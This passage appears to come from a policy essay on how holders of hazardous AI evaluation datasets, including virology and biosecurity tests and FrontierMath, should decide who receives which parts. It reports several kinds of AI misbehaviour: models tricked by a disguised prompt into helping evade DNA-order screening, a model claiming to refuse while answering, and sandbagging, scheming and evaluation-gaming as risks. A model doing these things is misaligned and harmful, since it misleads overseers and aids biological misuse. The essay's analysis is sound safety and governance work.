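The 122 withheld questions provided a test of the proxy. Scores on the published biology questions were similar to scores on the withheld ones, both before and after unlearning. If that holds generally, someone can use the published questions to check whether a model has dangerous biological knowledge, without seeing the hazardous ones.

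The evidence that the published questions are a close proxy for the withheld set comes from two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. The similarity in scores before unlearning is better evidence than the matching fall afterwards. Unlearning cut Zephyr's score on the published biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%, but it also cut the model's score on the ordinary virology questions in MMLU from 52.4% to 22.9%. It would therefore have lowered scores on almost any set of virology questions. Neither comparison shows whether the proxy would work for today's strongest models, which may answer nearly all the published questions and still differ on the hard ones.

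The Virology Capabilities Test takes the opposite approach to release. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions. The tracking site TakeOverBench, in *Biological weapons development*, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the company wrote that major laboratories share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. SecureBio also runs the test itself, and reported that a version of one unreleased model had beaten every other model it had tested on the virology questions. It maintains a public dashboard of scores for many models.

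This test is probably restricted while WMDP is public partly because of where its knowledge comes from. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says the test was meant to measure the kind of know-how that people pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations, whereas many of WMDP's biology questions came from open-access papers. A reader could in principle have found the answers to those questions without WMDP, which is harder to say of a question about a failed experiment whose answer came from a virologist's memory. Hazardous answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the *Beam Model Technical Report* says that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

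ABC-Bench comes between these two. Liu and colleagues published two of its three tasks, standard DNA assembly and programming a laboratory robot, in some detail. They left out the prompt for the third, in which an agent must get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on customers' orders. They argue that publication is acceptable because the tasks test capabilities already documented in the public literature. This is true of the first two tasks, but their results section attributes the models' weaker scores on the third to the lack of a published protocol. Their argument therefore fails for the task where it matters most, and the case for publishing depends on their having withheld that prompt.

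There may be another reason to keep that prompt private, although Liu and colleagues don't give it. They worded the prompt to hide its malicious purpose. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognized that purpose and refused every time, but several other models did the task. The prompt is a tested way to get some models to help with a malicious task, so it also belongs among the elicitation techniques in Shevlane and colleagues' list of hazards.

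*BioSecBench-Refusal* and *BioDisclose* both trade off complete examples against coverage. *BioSecBench-Refusal* gives two complete examples, so readers can judge how realistic and difficult those tasks are, but they can't check the other evaluations. *BioDisclose* replaces sensitive names, quantities and procedural details with placeholders. Readers can see how the whole test is organised, but they can't run the original prompts or judge whether the missing details made them harder to answer.

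### Is there any point in hiding public facts?

Supporters of publication can argue that test items drawn from the open literature give an attacker very little. An attacker could already find the papers, and one who struggles to understand them will not get far with a multiple-choice quiz. Li and colleagues make a version of this argument when they say that some of the riskier areas they cover consist mainly of things a low-skilled person could readily find online.

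They also argue that keeping tests private had restricted research into reducing misuse, and that the lack of a public benchmark was holding back work on unlearning in particular. They add that private tests tend to examine a few specific routes to harm, so a low score gives little reassurance about the others.

Outsiders also need to see questions to know what a score means. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined the biological risk tests in developers' reports and found that question-and-answer tests made up around 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The institute's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that these were the only tests whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, usually because they could examine example questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that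 developers sometimes test under significant time pressure, and that a wider group of reviewers could find improvements if they had more detail.

Keeping test questions private can make scores harder to compare, as the Virology Capabilities Test shows on a small scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 279 questions in the full test, while AI Frontiers lists 322. The report excludes 172 questions because they need images, so Beam answered 107. The totals of 279 and 322 may describe different versions of the test, or one may be a mistake. Readers without a copy of the test cannot tell, so they cannot be sure that two companies' scores refer to the same questions.

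One could also argue that hiding questions from the public protects little if a model that anyone can download outperforms trained biologists on them. On ABC-Bench's most sensitive task, one such model, Kimi K2.5, averaged 0.44 out of 1, while the 13 human experts who attempted it averaged 0.22.

The reply to the argument from public literature is that a good test contains more than facts. Experts have chosen which facts matter, put them in a usable form and confirmed the answers. An untrained attacker lacks this judgement, and published papers don't supply it. The reply about free models is similar. A model that scores 0.44 gets a good deal wrong, and its user may have no way of knowing which parts without the answer key or the marking program. The argument from public literature hardly applies to the virology test, since its makers set out to capture what the literature leaves out.

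It is unclear how much the experts' selection adds, because none of the test builders discussed here compared people who had a test with people who had only the literature. Such a study would be difficult to run safely. Without that evidence, the case for publication seems strongest for questions that come from open papers, avoid the critical steps and have passed an independent check, as most of WMDP's biology questions did. It is weakest for unpublished know-how and for marking programs that confirm whether an attempt works. The arguments are more evenly matched for a large, well-organised collection of public facts, where the decision probably depends more on how completely the collection covers a route to harm than on how alarming any one question sounds.

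Some of the drawbacks of secrecy come from giving too few people access, and a dataset's holder can reduce these without publishing it. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), biosecurity researcher Jaspreet Pannu says of hazardous biological data generally that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously. She notes that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are dangerous, so they have to guess. Test builders have the same problem. Li and colleagues relied on their experts' own risk models to decide which 122 questions to remove, and another group of experts might have chosen differently.

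### The 2023 proposal to share hard-to-find public material

In 2023, OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures. The term dates from the Cold War, when rival states set up crisis hotlines and invited observers to military exercises to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the participants' proposals, including that AI laboratories share datasets with each other.

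The datasets would mostly test when models refuse requests for safety or ethical reasons. They could include scientific information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as long as the parties could legally share it. Laboratories would then have a common measure, and small ones that can't afford many outside experts could test their models more thoroughly.

The proposal is unusual because it would share information that is public but sometimes hard to find. Shoker and colleagues argue that this information carries a comparatively low risk, so laboratories can try out sharing now. Sharing might be riskier later, if models begin to make biochemical discoveries and the datasets start to include unpublished findings. The researchers name scientific talent as the main obstacle. This somewhat weakens their claim about risk, because if expert labour is scarce, a finished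 dataset gives recipients the results of that labour. The proposal makes most sense for recipients who would use the data to improve safeguards, and it is a poor argument for posting the same material online.

Export controls also limit who can receive a dataset. Shoker and colleagues explain that American arms regulations govern the sharing of some technical information with foreigners, and that many laboratories avoid the problem by testing only with information the rules don't cover. A holder in the United States might therefore need permission to send questions to a testing institute in another country, even one it trusts. Nuclear tests can also be classified, which restricts sharing even within one country.

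The industry has since moved some way toward the proposal. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced what it called a first-of-its-kind information-sharing agreement. The circulation of the Virology Capabilities Test through the Forum is a clearer example because it involves an actual dataset. Sharing the test is bolder than the workshop's proposal in one respect, because much of the test's value lies in knowledge that isn't public. It is also narrower, because the workshop hoped to help small laboratories and build trust between countries, but the recipients Anthropic described were major laboratories.

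Academic researchers have fewer options. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests a middle category of information for trusted expert networks. But according to *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models handle biological requests at several levels of risk, most access policies still treat material as either public or private, with little guidance on what a verified researcher should be able to see.

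## How should a holder decide who receives which part?

Builders of hazardous tests have mostly decided separately for each test what to release. The policy of limited sharing follows a more general rule, decision relevance. A recipient gets a part of a dataset only if seeing that part could change a decision the recipient has to make. A holder can apply the rule by asking these questions in order.

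1. What does the recipient have to decide, and by when?
2. Which results would lead it to decide differently?
3. Would a score be enough, with its margin of error and human experts' scores for comparison?
4. If not, would a description of how the holder built and ran the test be enough?
5. If not, would a few sample items with their answers be enough?
6. If not, which parts of the full data does the decision depend on?

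Each of the last four steps reveals more than the one before, so the holder stops as soon as the recipient has enough information. This sequence is a synthesis, though it borrows from published schemes.

In the invented library test, a town council choosing between two models needs only the scores. If the models score 83 and 87 on 100 items, the council can reasonably choose on price. The head of another library, whose loan records are handwritten, needs the method description to find out that the test used typed files. An evaluator who counts 41 overdue books instead of 37 needs the item itself, because the dispute is about whether a book due on 14 March is overdue on that day. None of these people needs all 100 items, but someone who wants to run the test on a new model does, unless the holder will run it for them.

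Many decisions about dangerous capabilities resemble the council's. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a central coordinator receive reports of such capabilities and pass them to organisations that can respond. It suggests that governments could secure weak points and change policy, AI companies could reduce the immediate risk, and firms that rent out computing power could tighten security and keep records. These responses all depend on knowing what a model can do, but few would require the test questions that revealed it.

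The second question in the list is the easiest to skip, but a score is much less useful without an answer to it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, includes a sample passage in which a developer commits before testing to what its scores will mean. There, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill and calls for further tests. A recipient who has accepted that threshold can act on a score of 45% without seeing the questions, but would need more evidence at 70%.

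A recipient that needs the data for a decision may still be untrustworthy. An organisation can have an urgent decision to make and a badly protected server, so the holder has to check its security separately.

### Need-to-know and the default of openness

Security agencies have long used a similar rule. NIST's glossary entry *need-to-know* gives the official American definition, under which someone must require specific classified information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. Decision relevance is narrower because it depends on a specific decision, not a whole job. An analyst who works on biological weapons could claim that every question in a virology test is relevant to that job. But if the analyst's current task is to advise whether models now outperform human experts, a score is enough.

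The 9/11 Commission found that need-to-know works properly only if the holder can tell in advance who will need the information. In January 2000, the National Security Agency had undistributed information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the future hijackers. Someone could have obtained it by asking, but nobody did. The Commission also found that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

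It proposed that agencies write each report in its most shareable form, separate from the sources and methods behind it. Readers could then ask for more detail, and the system would record who had seen what. The sequence from scores to full data follows the same idea.

Part of this became official policy under ODNI's *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information Within the Intelligence Community* (2009), a directive from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. Agencies must let cleared staff with a relevant task find out that information exists, even if they can see only a description of it. If they ask for the content, the holder must presume that they need it. The holder can refuse if specific facts show that the risk of sharing significantly outweighs the need, or if the law forbids sharing. It must also weigh the risk of refusing, including the risk that someone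 will reach a wrong judgement without the information.

The directive is good evidence that refusing to share information does serious harm, because it came from a community with strong reasons to value secrecy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* (2011), leaks damage national security, but intelligence that never reaches the officials who need it wastes the money spent collecting it. But the presumption in favour of the requester works partly because the requester already has a security clearance. The holder of an AI test deals with companies and universities that it has not vetted and cannot discipline.

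ISED's default of openness requires the holder to name a danger before withholding anything. The choice between this default and a restrictive one depends largely on which mistakes the holder can undo. The holder cannot take back a published dataset, but it can reverse a mistaken refusal if someone notices the mistake. This is a good reason to restrict hazardous questions by default, but a much weaker one when the only danger is contamination, since the holder can write new questions.

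### The Canadian scheme

ISED groups recipients by type (the public, trusted actors and developers) rather than by decision. Trusted actors may receive more sensitive information than the public, under suitable controls. Developers may need detailed findings about their own systems, including vulnerabilities, so they can fix them.

The scheme restricts hazardous datasets more tightly than findings. Only vetted recipients with a legitimate need may see their questions, and everyone else gets the method, metadata and possibly synthetic examples.

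The metadata could cover question types, languages, creation date, and whether any answers depend on time or place, as in ISED's example of asking who the prime minister of Canada is. Synthetic examples are invented items that show what the real ones look like without revealing any of them. They can mislead if the holder makes them safe by making them easier than the real items. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask reports to state whether an example is representative, and their own sample gives an item's difficulty as the 54th percentile of the test.

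ISED also covers records of attacks that got past a model's safeguards. An evaluator could send these securely to the model's developer or to government members of the international evaluation network. Public reports should leave out any details of the metrics, procedure or test set that would help someone repeat the attacks. Evaluators should also consider what a reader could infer from what they release, since several harmless documents can together reveal a hidden question.

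The scheme does not settle who does the vetting or what counts as proof of a legitimate need. SecureBio, which both builds and runs tests, does not fit neatly into any of the three audiences. Developers get findings about their own models, but the scheme doesn't specify how many of the questions they should see. Decision relevance could help with this if a recipient's type set the most it could receive and the decision it had to make determined how much of that it got.

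### Tightening control as capabilities grow

A holder also has to decide when to share, and whether to change the rules as models improve. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes an answer to both questions for what developers learn about their models' capabilities, and a dataset holder can adapt it. The paper starts from red lines, which are levels of risk that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. It then works backwards to precursory capabilities, the simpler skills a model needs before it can do the dangerous thing. For example, emptying a vault requires picking locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them.

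Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones that lead up to the red line. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the first zone, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it can lie about its capabilities, and in the last zone it can game evaluations undetected.

Under Pistillo and Stix's proposal, a developer would report each precursor capability to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests detect it, before releasing the model. The institute would protect reports more strictly as the capability approached the red line, and could mark them as controlled, classify them, or restrict them to cleared staff assigned to that topic. Pistillo and Stix favour these institutes because the institutes have technical staff, do not compete with developers, and mostly lack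 regulatory powers, so companies have less to fear from being frank. The EU AI Office does have regulatory powers, so they suggest a firewall between its testing and enforcement staff.

A dataset holder could use the zones to sort test items, sharing those that test basic skills fairly widely and those close to the red line with very few recipients. This is harder in biology than in the vault example because an attacker may have several routes to the same result, in which case few individual skills are strictly necessary. A complete map of the zones would itself be hazardous because it would outline the route to harm.

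Need and secrecy also conflict. As a model approaches the red line, more decisions depend on exactly what it can do, but fewer people are allowed to see the evidence. Pistillo and Stix borrow a partial remedy from intelligence reports, the tearline, a section that gives the substance without the sources or methods so that more people can read it. They propose it for institutes in different countries, but it would also work within one country. A tearline for a biology test could state that a model now completes a particular laboratory step without help, and leave out the questions that showed it.

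### Parts and recipients

A single label, such as "restricted", is too blunt for a whole dataset because the parts differ in what they reveal and in who can use them. The table below gives starting points for a test whose questions are hazardous and easy to contaminate. It combines sources with inference because no published scheme covers every part. McCaslin and colleagues and ISED support most of the public column, and ISED supports giving developers evidence of vulnerabilities. Most of the other cells are inferences from what each recipient has to decide.

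| Part | Model developer | Third-party evaluator | National security body | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | A few samples, to check that the test suits its model; it could train on the full set | All, if it runs the test | Samples, or all if it has to compare them with threats it knows about | One example, redacted if necessary, to show the difficulty |
| Answer keys | For the samples, so that it can dispute the marking | All, to mark answers and find errors | For the items its experts check | For the example, unless the answer is hazardous |
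| Rubrics | General rules only, because detailed ones show what earns points | All, to mark as the holder does | Those for the most dangerous tasks, to judge whether a passing answer would work in practice | A summary of the marking |
| Task code | Whatever its model needs to run properly, without the marking program | All, to rerun the test | Only if it runs the test itself | The general harness, so that others can find faults |
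| Transcripts | Those in which a safeguard failed, so that it can fix the safeguard | All, to catch cheating and faulty tasks | Those showing the most dangerous steps, for its experts to assess | Redacted extracts, to show what the model did |
| Item-level scores | Scores by topic, because scores for each item would help it tune answers | All, to work out margins of error and compare models | Scores by stage of an attack, to see where a model helps most | The overall score with its margin of error |
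| Design documents | All, to understand what a result means for release | All, to judge whether the test measures the intended skill | All, to see which threats the test omits | All but the details that map a route to harm |

A developer that submits many versions of a model and sees the result on each item can work out which changes help, even without seeing the questions or answer key. But an evaluator needs these item-level scores because comparing two models question by question is more precise than comparing their totals.

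Some cells in the developer column may be unenforceable, because a developer that hosts its own model receives the items and transcripts anyway.

Design documents are the easiest part to share widely and the part evaluators most need. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that interpreting results accurately can require extensive knowledge of how a test was developed.

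Published proposals disagree about the minimum the public should receive. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts a statement of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, without an exact score. Companies would give the full methods and results confidentially to government safety institutes, which would write public summaries. McCaslin and colleagues expect at least one example item with an answer, and allow heavy redaction. Their minimum seems better for most tests, because readers need some idea of a test's difficulty to interpret a threshold.

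### One virology test and three recipients

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test shows how much these needs can differ. SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The later version scored 52.0%, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

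Suppose OpenAI is the first recipient and has to decide whether the model needs strong biological safeguards at release. OpenAI could base much of that decision on the score, because the model did better than every expert who had taken the test. It would also need some of the method, including which version SecureBio tested and how often the model refused to answer. The model never refused on this test, but Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so its high score on the rest comes from a small and possibly unusual sample. OpenAI would not need the questions to make this decision.

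A developer would need more detail to fix a safeguard. In a separate set of protein-design tasks, SecureBio found that the model sometimes said it was refusing and then gave much of the answer. SecureBio published one such response, replacing the dangerous objective and the correct answers with descriptions in brackets. Readers can see the fault in the redacted version, but OpenAI's engineers would probably need the full transcript to find the cause.

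If the second recipient is an independent evaluator deciding whether to endorse a claim that GPT-5.5 is better at virology than a rival model, it needs more than the score. SecureBio gives a margin of 0.3 points, which is too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. With 322 questions, that uncertainty could be as much as 5.5 points either way. It matters a lot when the rival model scores 49%, though it makes no difference to a comparison with experts, who score 22.1%. The evaluator needs item-level scores for both models, and also the items and answer keys if it wants to check the marking.

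It also has to know which version of the test each model took. The shorter test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* is a second version, released in July 2026, three months after SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. The two models' scores therefore come from different tests with the same name. The holder can prevent this confusion by publishing a version number and a question count, which reveal nothing hazardous.

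The third recipient is a national security body, and what it needs depends heavily on the decision it is making. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions a national security briefing on model capabilities and a presentation to policymakers who work on export controls. Officials deciding whether to tighten a control can get much of what they need from scores, expert comparisons and a description of the topics. But suppose an agency knows from secret sources that a particular group is stuck on one laboratory technique, and it wants to know whether models can help with that technique but can't tell the holder which one it is. The holder can't judge which items are relevant, so it has to either refuse or hand over every item and let the agency search. Handing them over is probably reasonable for this test, which excludes overtly hazardous material, but the decision would be harder for the pathogen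 test.

### What an extra recipient costs

Every recipient adds some risk of a leak. Suppose five organisations hold a dataset and each has an independent 3% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that none of them leaks it is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 14%. With *n* recipients, each with an independent yearly chance *p* of leaking, the risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

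| Recipients | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 36.7% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 45.6% | 83.9% |

The 3% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With five recipients, the yearly risk of at least one leak is about 5% if each has a 1% chance of leaking and 41% if each has a 10% chance. The assumption that recipients leak independently matters less. If they share a weak point, such as the same contractor, their leaks will tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one will be lower than 14%. The chance is highest, at 15%, if no two ever leak in the same year.

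A sixth recipient adds 0.03 × 0.859, or about 2.6 percentage points, to the yearly chance of a leak. When the main danger is contamination, the holder can estimate this added risk in dollars. The WMDP questions cost over $200,000 to write and check, so a sixth recipient of a similar dataset would add about $5,000 a year in expected replacement costs. A recipient that uses the data to catch one misleading safety claim is easily worth that. The loss is greater if nobody detects the leak, since people will go on making decisions with a contaminated test. Even so, replacement cost alone rarely justifies refusing a competent evaluator.

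Leaks of hazardous content are different because writing new questions doesn't undo the harm. If the expected harm from a leak is $50 million, sharing with a sixth recipient adds an expected cost of about $1.3 million a year. Nobody can estimate that harm with much confidence, but the calculation shows why a holder might give a cyber test to ten evaluators and a pathogen test to two.

Choosing recipients carefully can matter more than limiting their number. If four careful organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking the dataset in a year and a fifth, careless one has a 15% chance, the yearly risk of a leak is 18%. Without the careless one, the risk is 4%.

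The holder can also share less with each recipient. Suppose a dataset has 300 items. If all five recipients hold the full set, the holder can expect to lose about 42 items a year. If each holds a different set of 60, the expected loss is 9 items a year, and the holder can tell from the leaked items who lost them. But a score based on 60 items has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so separate samples suit recipients who want to inspect the test better than those who have to measure a model.

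### Who decides what is relevant?

*Access to Classified Information* (1995), a presidential order published in the Federal Register, defined need-to-know as a determination by the authorised holder of the information. But the holder of an evaluation dataset has an interest in who receives it. A developer that holds a test has a reason to judge critics' requests irrelevant. Thurnherr and colleagues note that independent evaluators who depend on continued demand from AI companies may be tempted to produce favourable assessments, and the same temptation could affect their decisions about access. Requesters also have an interest in the decision, and almost anyone can think of a use that would justify seeing the data.

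Some holders state no criteria for access. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) withholds the full set of questions in VirBench, a test of AI agents on virus data, to keep them out of training data. It encourages researchers who want the questions to write to its authors. That may work well for a small academic test, but a rejected applicant would not know which criterion they had failed to meet.

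Under ODNI's directive, an American intelligence agency that refuses a request for information must give written reasons, and the requester can appeal. Under ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009), review boards from both agencies try to resolve the dispute. If they fail, it goes to the Director of National Intelligence.

AI testing has no comparable official with authority over all the parties, so a university that a company turns down has nowhere to appeal. Holders could still copy the easier parts of the procedure by publishing their criteria, giving reasons for each refusal, and reporting how many requests they grant. Without these steps, a holder could easily cite decision relevance to justify refusals made for other reasons.

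Developers' existing promises do not settle who should receive which part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 90% for sharing results with the public, the government and the company's own oversight bodies, and 50% for replication by third parties. The company had promised to release key materials with sensitive information removed, but had not required anyone to repeat the tests.

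Recipients may also be unable to tell what is relevant until they have seen the data, as the 9/11 Commission pointed out. This is especially true of errors, because outsiders who haven't read an answer key can't request an item on the grounds that its key is wrong. OpenAI found the faulty items in SWE-bench Verified because it could examine the tests. Metadata and samples help recipients make better requests, but they won't reveal most individual mistakes.

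The best remedy is probably to make an exception for at least one competent evaluator that is independent of both the holder and the developers under test, and give it the whole dataset without requiring it to name a decision. This adds one recipient to the calculation above, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for any test that influences whether a company releases a model.

A policy limited to developers, evaluators and national security bodies works poorly for academics, small developers, foreign governments and the public, who also make decisions. At least one sensitive test is already shared more widely. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the Virology Capabilities Test is available to safety teams, regulatory bodies and academic researchers working on the safety of AI in biology. The Forum is more cautious with a newer set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.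 The prompts and the related research papers are awaiting a review of whether releasing them would be hazardous.

The virology test's policy is easier to defend than a fixed list of three groups. An academic who has to decide whether a published safety claim is true may need the questions more than a developer that only wants its score. If the academic can store the questions securely, it should not matter whether they belong to one of the three groups. The list is useful mainly as a shortcut, because a holder can vet a government agency more easily than an unknown laboratory.

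A small developer has to make the same release decision as a large one but may lack secure storage. In that case, the holder could run the test and return the scores. Export rules may also apply to sharing with foreign governments, even when their need is obvious.

The holder cannot give the public hazardous questions, but voters and journalists still have to judge whether companies and governments are handling the risk properly. A score alone is little help with that. The design documents and one representative example, redacted if necessary, would give them something to question. The holder should also review what it withholds at fixed intervals, because some questions will become safe to publish once the relevant software flaw is patched or the answer is in standard textbooks. Axios reports a similar recommendation that governments regularly reassess and refine restrictions on hazardous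 biological data as the science changes.

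## Should developers see the tests used to judge their models?

Model developers are the hardest of the three groups to decide about. They can do the most with a private test, because they can change the model in response to it, and they have the strongest motive to misuse it. Giving them a few sample items is a reasonable starting point, but some developers have had far more access, partly for good reasons.

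### What a developer can do with its own copy

A developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If it has the test, it can run it on every checkpoint and see roughly when an ability appears. An outside evaluator who gets a nearly finished model for a week can't do that. This is a strong argument for giving developers access to tests of dangerous abilities, since a developer that learns halfway through training that its model can help with cyberattacks still has time to tighten security.

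Access also lets a developer dispute how its model was scored. The best case to examine is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissions from mathematicians, because OpenAI has had most of it. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two problems from Tier 4, the hardest part, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* says GPT-5.2 Pro should have had credit for both. A developer that can read the answer keys might catch such faults sooner. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. OpenAI had by then held most of the problems and solutions for more than a year, so whatever it reported, its access hadn't kept the test free of errors.

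Developers usually know best how to draw out a model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. It can greatly change a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's own *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) confirms the figure for a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing long tasks, but gives 62.7% for the standard harness. Technical faults can also affect a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that connection errors affected 8 of 48 problems when Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Epoch generally marked those problems wrong, and the model scored 2%.

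Developers can give all of this help without seeing the questions. OpenAI could supply its harness features, and xAI advised Epoch on how long to let each response run. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a test in which the developers of an AI system for research mathematics supplied the whole system. Epoch typed in the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, a record at the time, though this may partly reflect how much computing it used, since it had no limit on model calls or the amount of text. Elicitation is therefore a weak reason to give developers a dataset.

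Repairing safeguards is a better reason to show developers the tests. But a developer that sees which requests got past a safeguard might block only those requests and pass the retest without fixing the underlying weakness. The dataset's holder can guard against this by retesting with different items aimed at the same weakness.

### How access can spoil the result

The crudest abuse is to train on the test items. Tuning a model to the test's format is harder to judge. FrontierMath requires the model to submit its answer as a Python function that takes no input, prints nothing and finishes within 30 seconds. Training a model to follow those rules would raise its score without improving its mathematics, but it would also remove failures that have nothing to do with mathematics. Every developer can do this, because Epoch publishes the instructions and twelve sample problems. The unfair advantage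 comes from knowing which topics the hidden problems cover and how the problem writers tend to disguise shortcuts.

A developer can also use the test to choose between versions of its model without training on the test questions. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* raises the possibility of validating a process reward model, a model that scores the steps of another model's reasoning. If a developer tries ten of these scorers and keeps the one that produces the best results on a private test, the test has shaped the model even though none of its questions entered the training data.

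Some people object to developers having access to the tests even if the final score is honest, because they consider a good, difficult test a research tool. In the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, one reader argued that a developer with the test can run it on many small models to find better designs, which speeds up progress much more than a single score for a finished model would. Another thought the acceleration was probably worth it because the public learns what is coming. How much a test speeds up research is hard to measure from outside, but the first reader is surely right that the number of runs matters more than access alone.

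A developer that runs its own tests can report selectively without cheating, by publishing its best run or leaving out a test on which it did badly. A session description for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference presents this as a known practice among laboratories but offers no evidence. Charnock and colleagues argue that giving outside evaluators lasting access to the same model makes it harder to pick out only the good runs.

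A developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because a high score can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release. If it has the test questions, it could train the model to fail or refuse them while leaving most of the dangerous knowledge in place. Restricting access therefore matters at least as much for these tests as for mathematics tests, and checking only for inflated scores would miss the problem.

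### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or write them up in online tools such as Overleaf. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 25.2% on the test. The previous best was 2.0%. A new version of Epoch's paper, posted the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the more than 60 contributors had believed that only Epoch would use their work.

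The LessWrong post brought this to wide attention in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied there that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. He added that OpenAI employees had publicly called FrontierMath a "strongly held out" test. He said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors.

Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 announcement.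 Epoch said it had approached several funders, and that building a test of this quality takes substantial resources. One reader of the LessWrong post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate the cost at $400,000 to $2 million.

Besiroglu wrote that the contract prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data, but Epoch later said the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if Epoch was free to mention the company without naming it, and Besiroglu did say that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians this. Those contributors would still not have known that the sponsor could read the problems, which is probably what they most needed to know.

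A bigger difficulty is that in December 2024 Epoch had no finished held-out set with which to check the claim that o3 scored 25.2%. Besiroglu described the set as unseen by OpenAI and as a way to verify the model's abilities independently. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it and had not yet verified o3's score. Epoch's formal statement also said it was still finalising the set, and that OpenAI would get the 50 problem statements but not the solutions. A company with many mathematicians and strong models can work out some answers from the statements. Glazer personally thought the score was legitimate.

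Critics focused on OpenAI's verbal promise. One commenter told Epoch to get the promise in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse. A contributor to the dataset doubted that this would help, since outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise, and people often train on test data without noticing. In Fortune, Meyer (2025) quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted to know what OpenAI had seen and whether it had used it to generate similar data. "If they are not transparent," Marcus said, "we should not take them seriously."

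Marcus's verdict on the score goes too far, but he was right that outsiders couldn't check the score. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch wasn't involved in OpenAI's runs, and suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing or a different set of problems (180, where Epoch used 290). The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. These differences could easily account for the gap, but because OpenAI had the problems, outsiders couldn't rule out that it had used them improperly.

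### Did the access raise OpenAI's scores?

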